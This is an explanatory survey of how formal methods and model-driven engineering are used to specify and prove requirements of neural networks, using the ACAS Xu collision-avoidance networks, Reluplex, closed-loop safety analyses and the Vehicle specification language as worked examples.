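# Formal methods and model-driven engineering for specifying and proving requirements of neural networks

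## Specifying and proving requirements for neural networks

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for specifying what a computer system must do and proving that it does so. In model-driven engineering, engineers describe a system in structured models, often using small purpose-built languages, and programs turn those models into working code. Both fields developed around software that people write line by line. Over roughly the past decade, researchers have tried to apply them to neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on examples. A recurring obstacle is that people tend to choose neural networks for tasks that nobody can define exactly.

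A requirement is what people need a system to do, and they usually state it first in ordinary language ("the car must keep its distance"). A formal specification restates the requirement in mathematics or logic so that a computer can check it. This translation can go wrong in many ways.

### What a trained network is

A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns another. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) starts with about the smallest one possible, f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1). It multiplies its input by a weight, 2, adds a constant, 1, and replaces any negative result with zero, a step called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Practical networks arrange thousands or millions of these units in layers, and each layer works on the outputs of the one before. Without a step like ReLU, all the layers together could be replaced by a single multiplication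 and addition. Training automatically adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a collection of examples. The weights then stay fixed, so the trained network is an ordinary function that a computer evaluates by arithmetic.

So the whole program is open to inspection, and yet reading it rarely tells anyone what it is for. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes, compares two tiny networks of the same shape, each with two inputs (call them a and b), three ReLU units and one output. The first computes

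max(0, a − b) + max(0, b) − max(0, −b)

The last two terms always come to b, and the first term adds whatever a has over b, so the network returns the larger of its two inputs. A patient reader can see that. The second network computes

0.24 · max(0, 0.33a + 0.2b) + 0.84 · max(0, −0.1a + 1.13b) + 0.97 · max(0, 1.03a − 1.03b) + 0.07

and here it is much harder to see anything. Bollig works out three outputs, the first three rows below, and they look like a slightly sloppy version of the same maximum. The fourth row, which follows from the same weights, spoils that guess.

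| Inputs a, b | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 2 | 3 | 3.049 |
| 4, 9 | 9 | 9.026 |
| 4, 93 | 93 | 92.79 |
| −5, −3 | −3 | 0.07 |

For −5 and −3, all three units return zero, so the output is just the constant 0.07. The three good test results gave no evidence about how the network behaves on negative numbers.

### Formal methods

People have been proving things about programs for almost as long as they have been writing them. Albarghouthi cites a 1949 proof by Alan Turing that a short routine for computing factorials always stops and returns the right answer. Engineers have since moved to much larger programs, proving that Airbus flight-control software has no run-time errors and that an entire operating-system kernel, seL4, matches an abstract description of its behaviour.

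*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes formal verification as a procedure with three inputs: a model of the system (S), a model of the environment in which it will work (E), and the property it should have (Φ). A verifier checks whether S satisfies Φ in E. If the property fails, the verifier usually supplies a counterexample, which is a specific input or run that violates the property, and some tools also supply a proof when the property holds.

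The answer is only as reliable as the three inputs, and E, the model of the environment, is the easiest to overlook. Engineers who verify a device driver can let the environment do anything within some constraints, and accept a model that includes behaviour that never occurs. Seshia and colleagues doubt that this works for a car in rush-hour traffic. If the other drivers in the model may do anything, some of them will always cause a crash, and the engineers will be overwhelmed by false alarms.

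For a single piece of code the scheme shrinks to a precondition, which is what one assumes about the inputs, and a postcondition, which is what must then hold of the outputs. Albarghouthi gives the example of a program that adds one:

{ x ≤ 0.1 }  r ← x + 1  { r ≤ 1 }

This statement means that for every x of at most 0.1, r is at most 1 after being assigned the value x + 1. It is false, because the counterexample x = 0.1 makes r equal to 1.1. An engineer could repair the statement by tightening the precondition to x ≤ 0 or loosening the postcondition to r ≤ 1.1. The mathematics doesn't determine which of the two the program's users need. Computer scientists call such statements Hoare triples, after Tony Hoare, who published a logic for proving them in 1969.

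A neural network fits into the middle slot as well as any other program does. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write the standard question as

for all x, P(x) implies Q(f(x))

where f is the trained network, P the precondition on its inputs and Q the postcondition on its outputs. In the earlier notation f is S, Q is Φ, and P is all that remains of E.

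For Bollig's second network, let P require both inputs to lie between 0 and 10, and let Q require an output of at most 10, as the true maximum would be. The inputs 10 and 0 violate this property because they give an output of 10.853. If Q instead allows outputs up to 11, the property holds, and the proof for this network is short. All three ReLU units enter the output with positive weights, so the output is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the inputs, and its highest value over the square of allowed inputs is at a corner. The outputs at the four corners are 0.07, 10.042, 9.994 and 10.853. All four are below 11, which proves the property for every allowed input. Testing alone could not prove it, because there are infinitely many allowed inputs.

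Larger networks mix positive and negative weights, so this shortcut no longer works, and a verifier may have to consider which units return zero and which do not. With n units there are up to 2ⁿ combinations. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) notes that the problem is NP-complete for the most popular kinds of network and property, so no known method is fast in every case. Networks of more than a few million neurons remain hard to verify in practice. A neural network verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if, given enough time, it always proves or disproves the property.

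S also needs care, because verifiers usually work on a copy of the network translated into an exchange format called ONNX, and the proof strictly applies to that copy. Cordeiro and colleagues warn that the copy and the original can behave differently, for instance when the verifier uses exact real numbers and the running network rounds them.

### Model-driven engineering

*Model-Driven Development of Complex Software* (France and Rumpe, 2007) describes model-driven engineering as an attempt to narrow the gap between the terms people use to think about a problem and the terms they use to program a solution. Developers write abstract models of the software, and tools transform these step by step into an implementation.

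Fowler, in *Domain-Specific Languages*, invents a company that installs secret compartments. One customer, Miss Grant, opens hers by closing the bedroom door and then, in either order, opening a drawer and switching on a light. Other customers want other sequences. Rather than program every controller from scratch, the company describes each one in a small language that has words for events, commands and states and for little else. The Eclipse Foundation's *Developing Domain-Specific Languages with Xtext* builds that language with a tool called Xtext. Part of Miss Grant's controller looks like this:

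```
state active
  drawerOpened => waitingForLight
  lightOn => waitingForDrawer
end
```

This text is a model, a machine-readable description of some aspect of a system. It is written in a domain-specific language, a small formal language for describing one kind of system or problem. The language has a metamodel, which *Bridging MDE and AI* (Rädler, Berardinelli and colleagues, 2023) defines as the set of modelling concepts, and the relationships among them, to which every model must conform. Here a page of grammar defines the metamodel: a controller has events, commands and states; a state has a name and any number of transitions; and a transition links one event to one state. Xtext uses the grammar to produce an editor that underlines mistakes as the user types.

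A template then turns the model into a running program. This is a model transformation, which automatically translates a model into another model, program code or a formal specification. *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses two further kinds, one that recovers a model from existing code and one that translates a model from one language into another.

To prove that the compartment is secure, someone first has to write down a property, for instance that the controller never unlocks the panel when the latest message from the door was "opened". The controller has only five states, so one can check this by hand. It reaches the unlocking state only after a "door closed" message, and a "door opened" message always sends it back to the start, so the property holds for the model. Proving that the panel in Miss Grant's actual bedroom never unlocks while the door is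 open also requires the assumption about E that the sensor reports every opening of the door.

Formal methods and model-driven engineering overlap, and France and Rumpe count formal specification languages such as Alloy and B among modelling languages. But a model may have no mathematical meaning. For example, the official definition of the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard set of diagrams for software design, is in ordinary prose. In *Formalizing UML State Machines for Automated Verification*, André, Liu and colleagues (2024) remark that "formal" in UML's "formal specification" could be taken to mean "formally adopted by the committee". They survey attempts from 1997 to 2021 to give UML's state diagrams an exact meaning, often by translating them into a formal language. Most of the tools researchers built for this have since disappeared.

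A formal specification need not generate anything. The triple about adding one gives a verifier something to check but doesn't produce a program. France and Rumpe also see a difference in breadth. Model-driven engineers want many overlapping views of the same system, whereas formal specification languages describe it from a few angles, such as its data or its possible states, because more expressive languages are harder to analyse by machine.

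Rädler and colleagues reviewed applications of model-driven engineering to AI and found them still at an early stage. They kept 18 of 1,335 candidate studies. Most of these dealt with designing and training the learning algorithm. Few covered the start of a project, when requirements should appear and people from different disciplines work out what the system is for.

### Data in place of a specification

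When Turing set out to prove a factorial program correct in 1949, mathematicians had already defined the factorial, so he only had to show that the code matched the definition. No such definition exists for a cat in a photograph or a correct translation from English to Hindi. Albarghouthi calls a full proof of correctness unrealistic for tasks like these, since people use deep learning for them because nobody can capture them mathematically. Bollig similarly argues that someone who could write down when a picture shows a dog would probably not need the network.

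Developers instead have labelled data, such as pictures marked "dog" or "cat". The labels are often the only statement of correct behaviour. Unlike a formal specification, which covers every input that meets its precondition, a data set covers only the inputs it contains. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 70,000 greyscale images of 784 pixels each. With 256 shades per pixel, there are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible images of that size. Nearly all of them are visual noise that doesn't matter, but some are digits that people will write in the future.

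Cordeiro and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to writing the specification. It should cover the inputs the network will meet in use and exclude noise, but in most cases no one has a precise mathematical definition of that set. Researchers usually substitute a small region around each training example and require the network's answer to stay the same within it, a property called local robustness.

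The labels may also contradict common knowledge. *Machine Learning with Requirements* (Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) discusses ROAD-R, a set of 22 driving videos with 41 possible labels and 243 logical rules about which labels can go together. For example, a traffic light cannot be red and green at once, and it cannot move. When researchers trained six kinds of network on the videos in the usual way, at least 89% of the predictions broke at least one rule, whatever the confidence threshold. Some of the training labels also broke rules, such as the one against marking a vehicle as both incoming and outgoing.

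The 89% is not a rate of dangerous errors, since it counts every prediction that breaks any of the 243 rules, grave or trivial. The rules themselves are perhaps the more useful result, because they show that people can write exact constraints on road scenes even though nobody can define a traffic light in terms of pixels. In a second example, Giunchiglia and colleagues trained models to predict a person's risk of developing diabetes within one year, two years and so on up to ten. The risk cannot fall as the period grows longer, but the neural networks, trained for accuracy, predicted a fall somewhere for more than 99% of patients.

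Most proofs about neural networks are proofs of partial properties like this, which even a useless system can satisfy. For example, a program that gives every patient a diabetes risk of zero for every period satisfies the rule. Engineers therefore separate verification, which shows that a system meets its formal specification, from validation, which checks that the specification captures what people actually need. A machine can do the verification because the system and its specification are both mathematical objects, but validation takes people who know the domain, and even they miss things. Albarghouthi, like some others in the field, considers specification harder than verification.

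### The verified AI proposal

Seshia and colleagues first proposed "verified AI" in July 2016, in a white paper for a workshop on AI safety and control at Carnegie Mellon University. They aimed for AI systems with strong, ideally provable, assurances of meeting mathematical requirements. Their 2017 text names five challenges: modelling the environment (E), writing the formal specification (Φ), modelling systems that learn (S), building computational engines fast enough for training, testing and verification, and designing systems that are correct by construction. Engineers could more or less take E, Φ and S for granted when the system was a circuit or a device driver.

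The 2017 text offers one principle for each challenge. For specification, it recommends stating what the whole system must do, such as keeping a minimum distance from other objects, instead of what its learned component must do. This requirement is easy to write down, but proving it requires a model of the traffic, so part of the difficulty moves back to the first challenge.

The 2022 revision keeps the five areas and puts three principles under each. The 2017 text mentions networks with thousands of parameters, but by 2022 those in the proposal's own driving example had up to 60 million. The revision treats the use of data as specification as a separate problem and suggests algorithms that infer formal specifications from data and observed behaviour. It also identifies an obstacle to scaling up. Engineers normally verify a large system by proving each part against its own specification and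 then combining the results, but a network that recognises pedestrians may never have a specification. Because some environments will always fall outside the model, the revision recommends monitors that watch the system while it runs and simpler, verified backups that can take over.

A claim that a neural network has been verified raises three questions. The first is where the requirement came from, which could be an engineer, a regulator, a data set or a study of human judgement. The second is whether the requirement was proved for every input in some stated set or the network did well on a number of tests. The third is what assumptions the result depends on about the inputs, the environment and the copy of the network given to the verifier.

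## Aircraft collision-avoidance networks and their written safety properties

The ACAS Xu networks are a set of 45 small neural networks that choose turns for an unmanned aircraft when another aircraft comes near. They are the oldest benchmark in neural network verification, according to Cordeiro and colleagues, and the field's classic success. Engineers had already computed what the networks should output before anyone trained them, which is an advantage few networks have.

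### A table too large for the aircraft

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) is a family of systems meant to replace the collision-avoidance system that large commercial aircraft must carry today. ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft. Its designers modeled an encounter between two aircraft as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to various next states with given probabilities and outcomes carry penalties. Collisions carry a large penalty and needless alerts a smaller one. A computer then calculated a score for every action in every state, so nobody wrote the rules by hand.

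*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes the resulting table. Seven quantities define a state: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), its heading relative to one's own, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The five advisories are "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed, weak left and right turns at 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left and right turns at 3 degrees per second. With 120 million states and five scores for each, the table exceeds 2 GB, even after engineers reduced it by a factor of 180. Certified aircraft computers couldn't hold it, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive.

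Julian and colleagues trained a neural network to reproduce the collision-avoidance lookup table, penalising errors more heavily when they could change which advisory ranked best. A single network for the whole table needed only 2.4 MB but took 50 times as long to run as a table lookup. They then split the table into 45 parts, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until loss of vertical separation, and trained a small network on each. Only one of these networks runs at a time, which made the system about as fast as the table. The versions that became the benchmark each have five inputs, five outputs and 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers.

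The table specifies correct behaviour far better than a set of labelled photographs does, because it gives an answer at every point of a grid covering the whole operating range. It doesn't specify what should happen between the points, where a network can in principle do anything.

### Two of the ten properties

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, wrote ten properties for these networks and built a verifier to check them. In the networks they used, the advisory with the lowest score wins. Property 1 concerns a distant, slow intruder:

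If the distance to the intruder is at least 55,947.691 ft, the aircraft's own speed is at least 1,145 ft/s and the intruder's speed is at most 60 ft/s, then the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500.

The property covers cases where the intruder is at least 17 km away and moves no faster than a car in town, while one's own aircraft flies at more than 1,250 km/h. Directions are unrestricted. The property requires the score for "clear of conflict" to be below a limit, but doesn't require the network to choose that advisory. Katz and colleagues call the limit "a certain fixed threshold" and don't explain where it came from.

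Property 3 concerns an intruder straight ahead and coming closer:

**If** the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 ft away and within 0.06 radians of straight ahead, its relative heading is at least 3.10 radians (π would be exactly head-on), the aircraft's own speed is at least 980 ft/s, and the intruder's speed is at least 960 ft/s, **then** "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score.

Both have the form of a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the outputs, and every condition is linear.

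### How Reluplex decides a property

Reluplex searches for a counterexample, which is an input that satisfies both the precondition and the negation of the postcondition. For property 1, a counterexample would be a distant, slow intruder for which "clear of conflict" scores above 1,500. If no such input exists, the property holds.

Most of a network is easy to search. Each weighted sum is a linear equation, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, either finds values that satisfy a whole list of them or shows that there are none. The ReLUs are the obstacle. Katz and colleagues give each ReLU two variables, the sum going in (b) and the value coming out (f), with f = max(0, b). This constraint isn't linear, but it has two linear cases:

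- active: b ≥ 0 and f = b
- inactive: b ≤ 0 and f = 0

A naive verifier would run simplex on every combination of active and inactive ReLUs, and 300 ReLUs have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex instead lets a ReLU constraint be violated temporarily, then repairs it by adjusting the ReLU's input b or output f. It splits the problem into the active and inactive cases only after repairing the same ReLU five times.

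Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network of one input x, two ReLUs and one output y:

b₁ = x,  b₂ = −x,  f₁ = max(0, b₁),  f₂ = max(0, b₂),  y = f₁ + f₂

The output equals the input only when the input is zero or more, though they describe the two as identical. For negative inputs, the network drops the minus sign. The search checks whether an input between 0 and 1 can give an output between 0.5 and 1.

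1. Set every variable to 0. All the equations hold, but y is below 0.5.
2. Raise y to 0.5. Now y = f₁ + f₂ fails, so raise f₁ to 0.5.
3. The first ReLU is now wrong, because f₁ is 0.5 while b₁ is 0. Raise b₁ to 0.5.
4. Now b₁ = x fails, so raise x to 0.5. This makes b₂ equal to −0.5.
5. The second ReLU is still right, since max(0, −0.5) = 0. Everything holds, and x = 0.5 is an answer.

This took no splits, but proving that something is impossible usually takes some. Suppose the property is that y stays below 1.1 for all x from −1 to 1. Reluplex searches for an x in that range with y ≥ 1.1. Simple bounds allow f₁ and f₂ to each be as large as 1, and therefore y to be as large as 2, so they don't rule this out. No repair can succeed, so Reluplex eventually splits on the first ReLU.

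- If it is active, x ≥ 0. Then b₂ = −x is at most 0, so f₂ = 0 and y = x, which is at most 1.
- If it is inactive, x ≤ 0 and f₁ = 0. Then y = f₂ = −x, which is again at most 1.

Neither case allows 1.1, so the property holds. One split was enough for two ReLUs, because fixing the first also fixed the second. Similarly, in the larger aircraft networks, splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs often fixed all the others.

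### What Reluplex proved and refuted

| Property | Requirement | Networks | Result | Time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, slow intruder: "clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | 45 | proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 (for the 41) |
| 2 | Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | 36 | proved for 1, refuted for 35 | 23 |
| 3 | Intruder close ahead and approaching: some turn | 42 | proved | 7.8 |
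| 4 | Intruder close ahead, flying away more slowly: some turn | 42 | proved | 3.5 |
| 5 | Intruder near and coming from the left: strong right | 1 | proved | 5.4 |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 50 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | no answer | – |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | refuted | 11 |
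| 9 | Intruder nearby after "weak right": strong left | 1 | proved | 28 |
| 10 | Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 5.5 |

Reluplex produced these 166 answers in about ten days of computing, which was a large step forward. Katz and colleagues also tried general-purpose solvers on eight much simpler questions about two of the networks, allowing four hours for each question. None of those solvers answered more than three, while Reluplex answered all eight, each within 93 seconds.

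Verification refuted two properties, for different reasons. Property 8 failed because a network's output differed from the table it was supposed to reproduce, so the engineers planned to retrain the network. Property 2 failed on 35 of 36 networks because of a mistake in the specification. The system has a strong bias towards repeating its previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away, and the engineers considered this acceptable, so they decided that the networks were fine.

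Katz and colleagues chose properties to show that the system advises no unnecessary turns, gives consistent advisories within a region, and advises no strong turns when there is plenty of vertical separation. Only properties 3 and 4 are plainly about flight safety, since they require a turn when an intruder is close ahead. Properties 5 and 9 are mixed, because the danger makes a turn necessary but the required direction comes from the advisories engineers expected to see. The other six describe how engineers expect a well-behaved system to act, and violating them would usually mean a needless or odd turn.

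Reluplex calculates with rounded numbers for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards against accumulated error don't guarantee soundness. To address this, Reluplex's successor, Marabou, can record a proof as a certificate that a separate checker goes through (Wu, Isac and colleagues, *Marabou 2.0*, 2024). The certificate is a tree of case splits with a short linear contradiction at the end of every branch. For the property of the two-ReLU network above, the tree would have two branches. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) uses the ACAS Xu networks as one of six benchmarks for making such proofs smaller.

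Marabou began as a rewrite of Reluplex but no longer uses the Reluplex procedure by default. It adds up the violations of all the ReLUs and tries to reduce the total to zero, rather than repairing ReLUs one by one. After each split, it also uses bound propagation to recalculate the possible range of every unit.

Verifiers have generally become much faster. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the organisers allowed 116 seconds for each of 186 ACAS Xu questions, so the whole set fits into six hours. To score on a question, a verifier must now answer it in less than two minutes, whereas Reluplex took an average of more than two and a half hours for each network on which it proved property 1. However, the hardware is newer, and a time limit doesn't show how many questions each tool answered.

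### The table as a specification

The ten properties cover only some of the networks' behaviour. Since the engineers have the full table, they could instead require the system to match it at every point. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) does this for two simplified, open-source relatives of ACAS X, one for turning and one for climbing or descending. The method runs the network on every grid point and records each error in a small correction table, which the system checks before using the network. The recommended networks match the full table on at least 97% of the points, and the combined system matches it on all of them. The combined system fits into the memory of current aircraft computers, some of which have 512 MB.

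This is perhaps the most straightforward use of a known answer, and it needs no neural network verifier. However, the guarantee applies only at the grid points, and the state spaces of the full systems are up to 10,000 times larger than those of the simplified ones. It also assumes that the table is correct. In the simulations by Julian and colleagues, the probability of a near mid-air collision per encounter was about 0.0147% with the table and 0.0145% with the final 45 networks.

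### Whether the aircraft stay apart

All ten properties are component properties. They concern one output for one input, whereas the system is meant to keep two aircraft apart over a minute or more of flight.

Property 3 illustrates the difference. It covers aircraft at most 1,800 feet apart that approach each other at roughly 1,940 feet per second or more. If they are at the same height, they meet in less than a second, and in that time a strong turn moves an aircraft sideways by little more than 20 feet. Passing within 500 feet counts as a near mid-air collision, so the proof guarantees an advisory to turn when no turn can prevent one. Safety depends on the advisories the networks gave in the preceding minute, and analysing those requires including the motion of the aircraft. Engineers call this a closed-loop analysis, because each advisory changes the aircraft's position and hence the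 network's next input.

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) try to prove that the closed loop is safe. They assume favorable conditions, in which the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows every advisory immediately and exactly, and the intruder flies straight at constant speed. They also round positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the network, which leaves finitely many inputs to check.

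The analysis works backwards from near mid-air collisions. It divides all possible near collisions into 1,267,200 groups and calculates, for each group, exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier under each advisory. It keeps the earlier states in which the network would have issued that advisory, then repeats the calculation from those states. If no earlier states remain, the near collisions in that group can't happen. If the earlier states include aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range, an encounter can begin normally and end in a near collision.

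The search usually found such an encounter in less than a minute. When Bak and Tran replayed these cases with the original networks and no rounding, the near collisions still happened. In one, a fast intruder approaches a slow aircraft, and the turn comes too late. In a second, more worrying case, the intruder is catching up from behind and the aircraft is already moving out of its path, but the system turns the aircraft back into the intruder's way. In a third, the advisory flips from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the intruder jumps from −π to π. This jump is an artefact of how the input measures angles, and Bak and Tran consider it a likely cause.

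Simulation would have missed most of these unsafe cases. Bak and Tran also ran batches of 1.5 million random encounters under the same assumptions. When both aircraft were at the same height, a batch contained 17 near collisions on average. When the vertical separation was shrinking, they saw only about seven in 150 million encounters, none with an own speed above 343 feet per second. They found one at 964 feet per second by working backwards. A system can therefore lower the overall risk of collision and still cause some collisions that wouldn't have happened without it.

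The system with rounded inputs was proved safe under narrower conditions. The proof for an aircraft that always flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second required 32 minutes and 3.7 million cases. With speeds fixed at 200 feet per second for the aircraft and 185 for the intruder, a proof took about a minute. These proofs don't carry over to the original networks.

### A specification derived from the aircraft's motion

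Bak and Tran analysed the networks and the aircraft's motion together, whereas Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) treat them separately in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*. They first prove a property of the motion, then use the proof to derive the requirements the network must meet.

Differential dynamic logic is a logic for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion described by differential equations. Their introductory example is a car following another one, and the statement to prove has this shape:

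start → [(controller; motion)*] distance > 0

It means that if the car starts in a permitted state, the distance is still positive after any number of rounds in which the controller acts and then the car moves. The controller in this proof is a control envelope, not a neural network. A control envelope is a rule that defines which actions are allowed in each state without choosing one. For example, the car may always brake as hard as it can, but it may accelerate only if certain conditions on distance and speed hold.

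A specification for the network follows from the finished proof. The precondition is the proof's invariant, a set of states that the system never leaves as long as the controller stays within the envelope. The postcondition is that the network chooses an action the envelope allows. A verifier can check this input-output property without analyzing the system's motion. Teuber and colleagues prove that if a sound verifier establishes the property, the system remains safe indefinitely with the network in control.

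The resulting formula is harder to verify because distances under acceleration involve squares, and ordinary verifiers accept only linear constraints. Teuber and colleagues therefore built a tool that replaces the curves with straight pieces, passes them to an ordinary verifier, and checks any suspected counterexample against the exact formula.

The analysis covered networks that advise pilots to climb or descend. These networks are related to ACAS Xu and have 270 ReLUs each. They were checked against an envelope from an earlier proof by Jeannin and colleagues, for every state with an intruder in level flight, a height difference of up to 8,000 feet and 6 to 40 seconds to go. The tool proved safety for two of the eight previous advisories, "do not climb" (in 21 minutes) and "do not descend" (in 17 minutes). For each of the other six, it ran for about four to five and a half hours and found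 between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of unsafe inputs. In one of these, the system has just told the pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, then tells the pilot to descend at the same rate, and the aircraft have a near mid-air collision six seconds later.

Even the two proofs are limited. When Teuber and colleagues let the intruder climb or descend, they found counterexamples for "do not climb" and "do not descend" as well. Their analysis also leaves out "clear of conflict", so it checks whether the other advisories can lead to a collision, but not whether the system issues one of them when it should. A network that always answered "clear of conflict" would pass, although it would fail property 3.

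## A car in a crosswind and one specification for training, checking and proof

Teuber and colleagues used one tool to prove an aircraft's motion safe and another to check the network, then joined the two results with a proof on paper. Vehicle is a domain-specific language meant to connect such results automatically. An engineer states a property of a neural network once, and Vehicle's compiler translates it for the software that trains the network, the verifier that checks it, and the theorem prover that handles the rest of the system. A theorem prover is software that checks every step of the proofs people write in it. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024) present the language in *Vehicle* with the example of a car on a windy road.

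### Why the car stays on the road

The road is straight and 6 metres wide, so the car is on the road when it is no more than 3 metres from the centre line. A crosswind pushes the car sideways, and the wind speed changes by at most 1 per time step. A sensor measures the car's position with an error of at most 0.25. At each step the controller receives the current and previous readings and returns a change in the car's sideways velocity. Boyer, Green and Moore published the original problem in 1990 with a hand-written controller. Daggitt and colleagues replace that controller with a small neural network.

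They describe the car in a theorem prover called Agda. One time step looks like this:

- new wind = old wind + shift
- new position = old position + velocity + new wind
- new reading = new position + sensor error
- new velocity = velocity + controller(new reading, old reading)

The proof that the car never leaves the road needs only one fact about the controller. Write x for the current reading and y for the previous one. Whenever both lie between −3.25 and 3.25, the controller must satisfy

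−1.25 < controller(x, y) + 2x − y < 1.25

The constants make sense after a little algebra. Suppose the sensor is exact and the wind holds steady. The car has just moved by x − y, so if the controller does nothing, it will move by x − y again, to 2x − y. The controller's output is added to that, so the middle expression is the car's predicted next position. The property requires this prediction to be within 1.25 metres of the centre.

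The actual position can differ from the prediction because the wind may shift by 1 and the readings may be wrong. An error of 0.25 in x counts twice, which makes 0.5, and an error in y adds another 0.25. In the worst case the car is less than

1.25 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 3

metres from the centre, so it is still on the road. The next reading is then less than 3 + 0.25 = 3.25 metres from the centre, which means that the controller's property applies again at the next step. If the car starts at rest on the centre line in still air, this argument repeats forever. By contrast, tools that calculate forward through all possible states rarely get beyond a few hundred steps, as Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) note in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*.

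The model's simplifications favor the car. The model treats the car as a point, checks its position only once per time step and puts no limit on how sharply it can steer. For a current reading of 3.25 and a previous reading of −3.25, the property requires the sideways velocity to change by about −9.75 in one step.

### Three lemmas and the embedding gap

Neural networks learn best from inputs of similar, moderate size, so this one doesn't receive positions in metres. A conversion first maps the range from −4 to 4 onto the range from 0 to 1:

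network input = (position + 4) / 8

Let e stand for this input conversion, f for the trained network, u for the conversion of its output (here the output needs none) and s for everything around the controller, including the car and the wind. The full system is s(u ∘ f ∘ e), where u ∘ f ∘ e means "apply e, then f, then u". Daggitt and colleagues split the safety proof into three lemmas:

| Lemma | Statement | In the example |
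|---|---|---|
| System | For every controller h, Φ(h) implies Ψ(s(h)) | Any controller with the property above keeps the car on the road |
| Conversion | For every network g, Ξ(g) implies Φ(u ∘ g ∘ e) | A network with the right property in its own numbers has the right property in metres |
| Network | Ξ(f) | This trained network has that property |

Here Ψ is the system property, Φ is the controller's property in real-world units, and Ξ is the property of the bare network. Seshia and colleagues used Φ for the property of the whole system. Together the lemmas prove Ψ(s(u ∘ f ∘ e)), meaning that the car with this network stays on the road.

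Theorem provers work well for the system lemma, since people have used them for decades to break proofs about ordinary software into parts, but they work poorly for the network lemma. The largest network that anyone had verified entirely inside a theorem prover had a few hundred neurons, according to Daggitt and colleagues, whereas specialised verifiers had handled properties of networks with up to millions of neurons.

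The conversion lemma suits neither kind of tool. Verifiers accept simple constraints on a network's inputs and outputs, but cannot handle any other computation in the conversions. In a theorem prover, someone would have to write out Ξ by hand, using numbers without physical meaning and perhaps for tens of thousands of inputs. Daggitt and colleagues call this the embedding gap. Engineers usually work around it by writing the specification three times, for the training software, the verifier and the theorem prover, and judging informally that the versions are equivalent.

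Conversions can also create meaningless inputs. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of a yes-or-no input that the network receives as 1 or 0. To keep verification fast, people usually let the verifier search every number in between, so it may return a counterexample at 0.97, which is neither yes nor no.

### From metres to the verifier's queries

In Vehicle, the engineer writes the conversion into the specification and states everything else in metres. The central lines are short:

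```
@network
controller : Input -> Output

normalise x = forall i . (x ! i + 4.0) / 8.0

@property
safe = forall x . safeInput x => safeOutput x
```

Two more definitions contain the limits of 3.25 and 1.25. A road engineer who has never trained a network could read this text and object to it, which makes validation easier.

The compiler then has to remove the metres, because a verifier's query can mention only the network's own inputs and outputs. Call the inputs x₀ (current reading) and x₁ (previous reading), and the output y₀. Solving the conversion for the position gives position = 8 × input − 4. The limits on the readings become

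(−3.25 + 4) / 8 = 0.09375  and  (3.25 + 4) / 8 = 0.90625

and the predicted position becomes

y₀ + 2(8x₀ − 4) − (8x₁ − 4) = 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y₀ − 4

A verifier searches for counterexamples, so Vehicle asks for violations. A prediction too far to one side means 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y₀ − 4 ≤ −1.25, and too far to the other side means that the same expression is at least 1.25. Moving the 4 across, and flipping the signs in the second case, gives the two queries that go to the verifier Marabou:

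- 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y₀ ≤ 2.75
- −16x₀ + 8x₁ − y₀ ≤ −5.25

In both queries, x₀ and x₁ must lie between 0.09375 and 0.90625. If neither query has a solution, the network has the property. If Marabou finds a solution, Vehicle converts it back to metres, so the engineer sees an input of 0.5 as a reading of 0 metres, the middle of the road.

This is easy to do on paper with two inputs but gets hard with more. *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey, 2024) explains that solving the equations number by number can take time proportional to the cube of the number of inputs, and even a small image has 784. The paper's compiler avoids this by eliminating whole arrays at once where it can, and in tests with up to 6,000 inputs the time grew only in proportion to the input size. It translated all ten aircraft properties from the previous section into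 42 queries in 0.47 seconds. It rejects conversions that it cannot invert, and specifications that mix "for every" and "there exists" in certain ways, such as "for every position there exists a wind such that…".

### The same text as a training penalty

A network trained only on examples often lacks the required property, so Vehicle can also use the specification during training. Training needs a loss, a number that measures how badly the network performs and changes smoothly as the weights change. A logical statement is either true or false, so it doesn't show the training algorithm which way to adjust the weights. A differentiable logic replaces true and false with degrees of falsehood.

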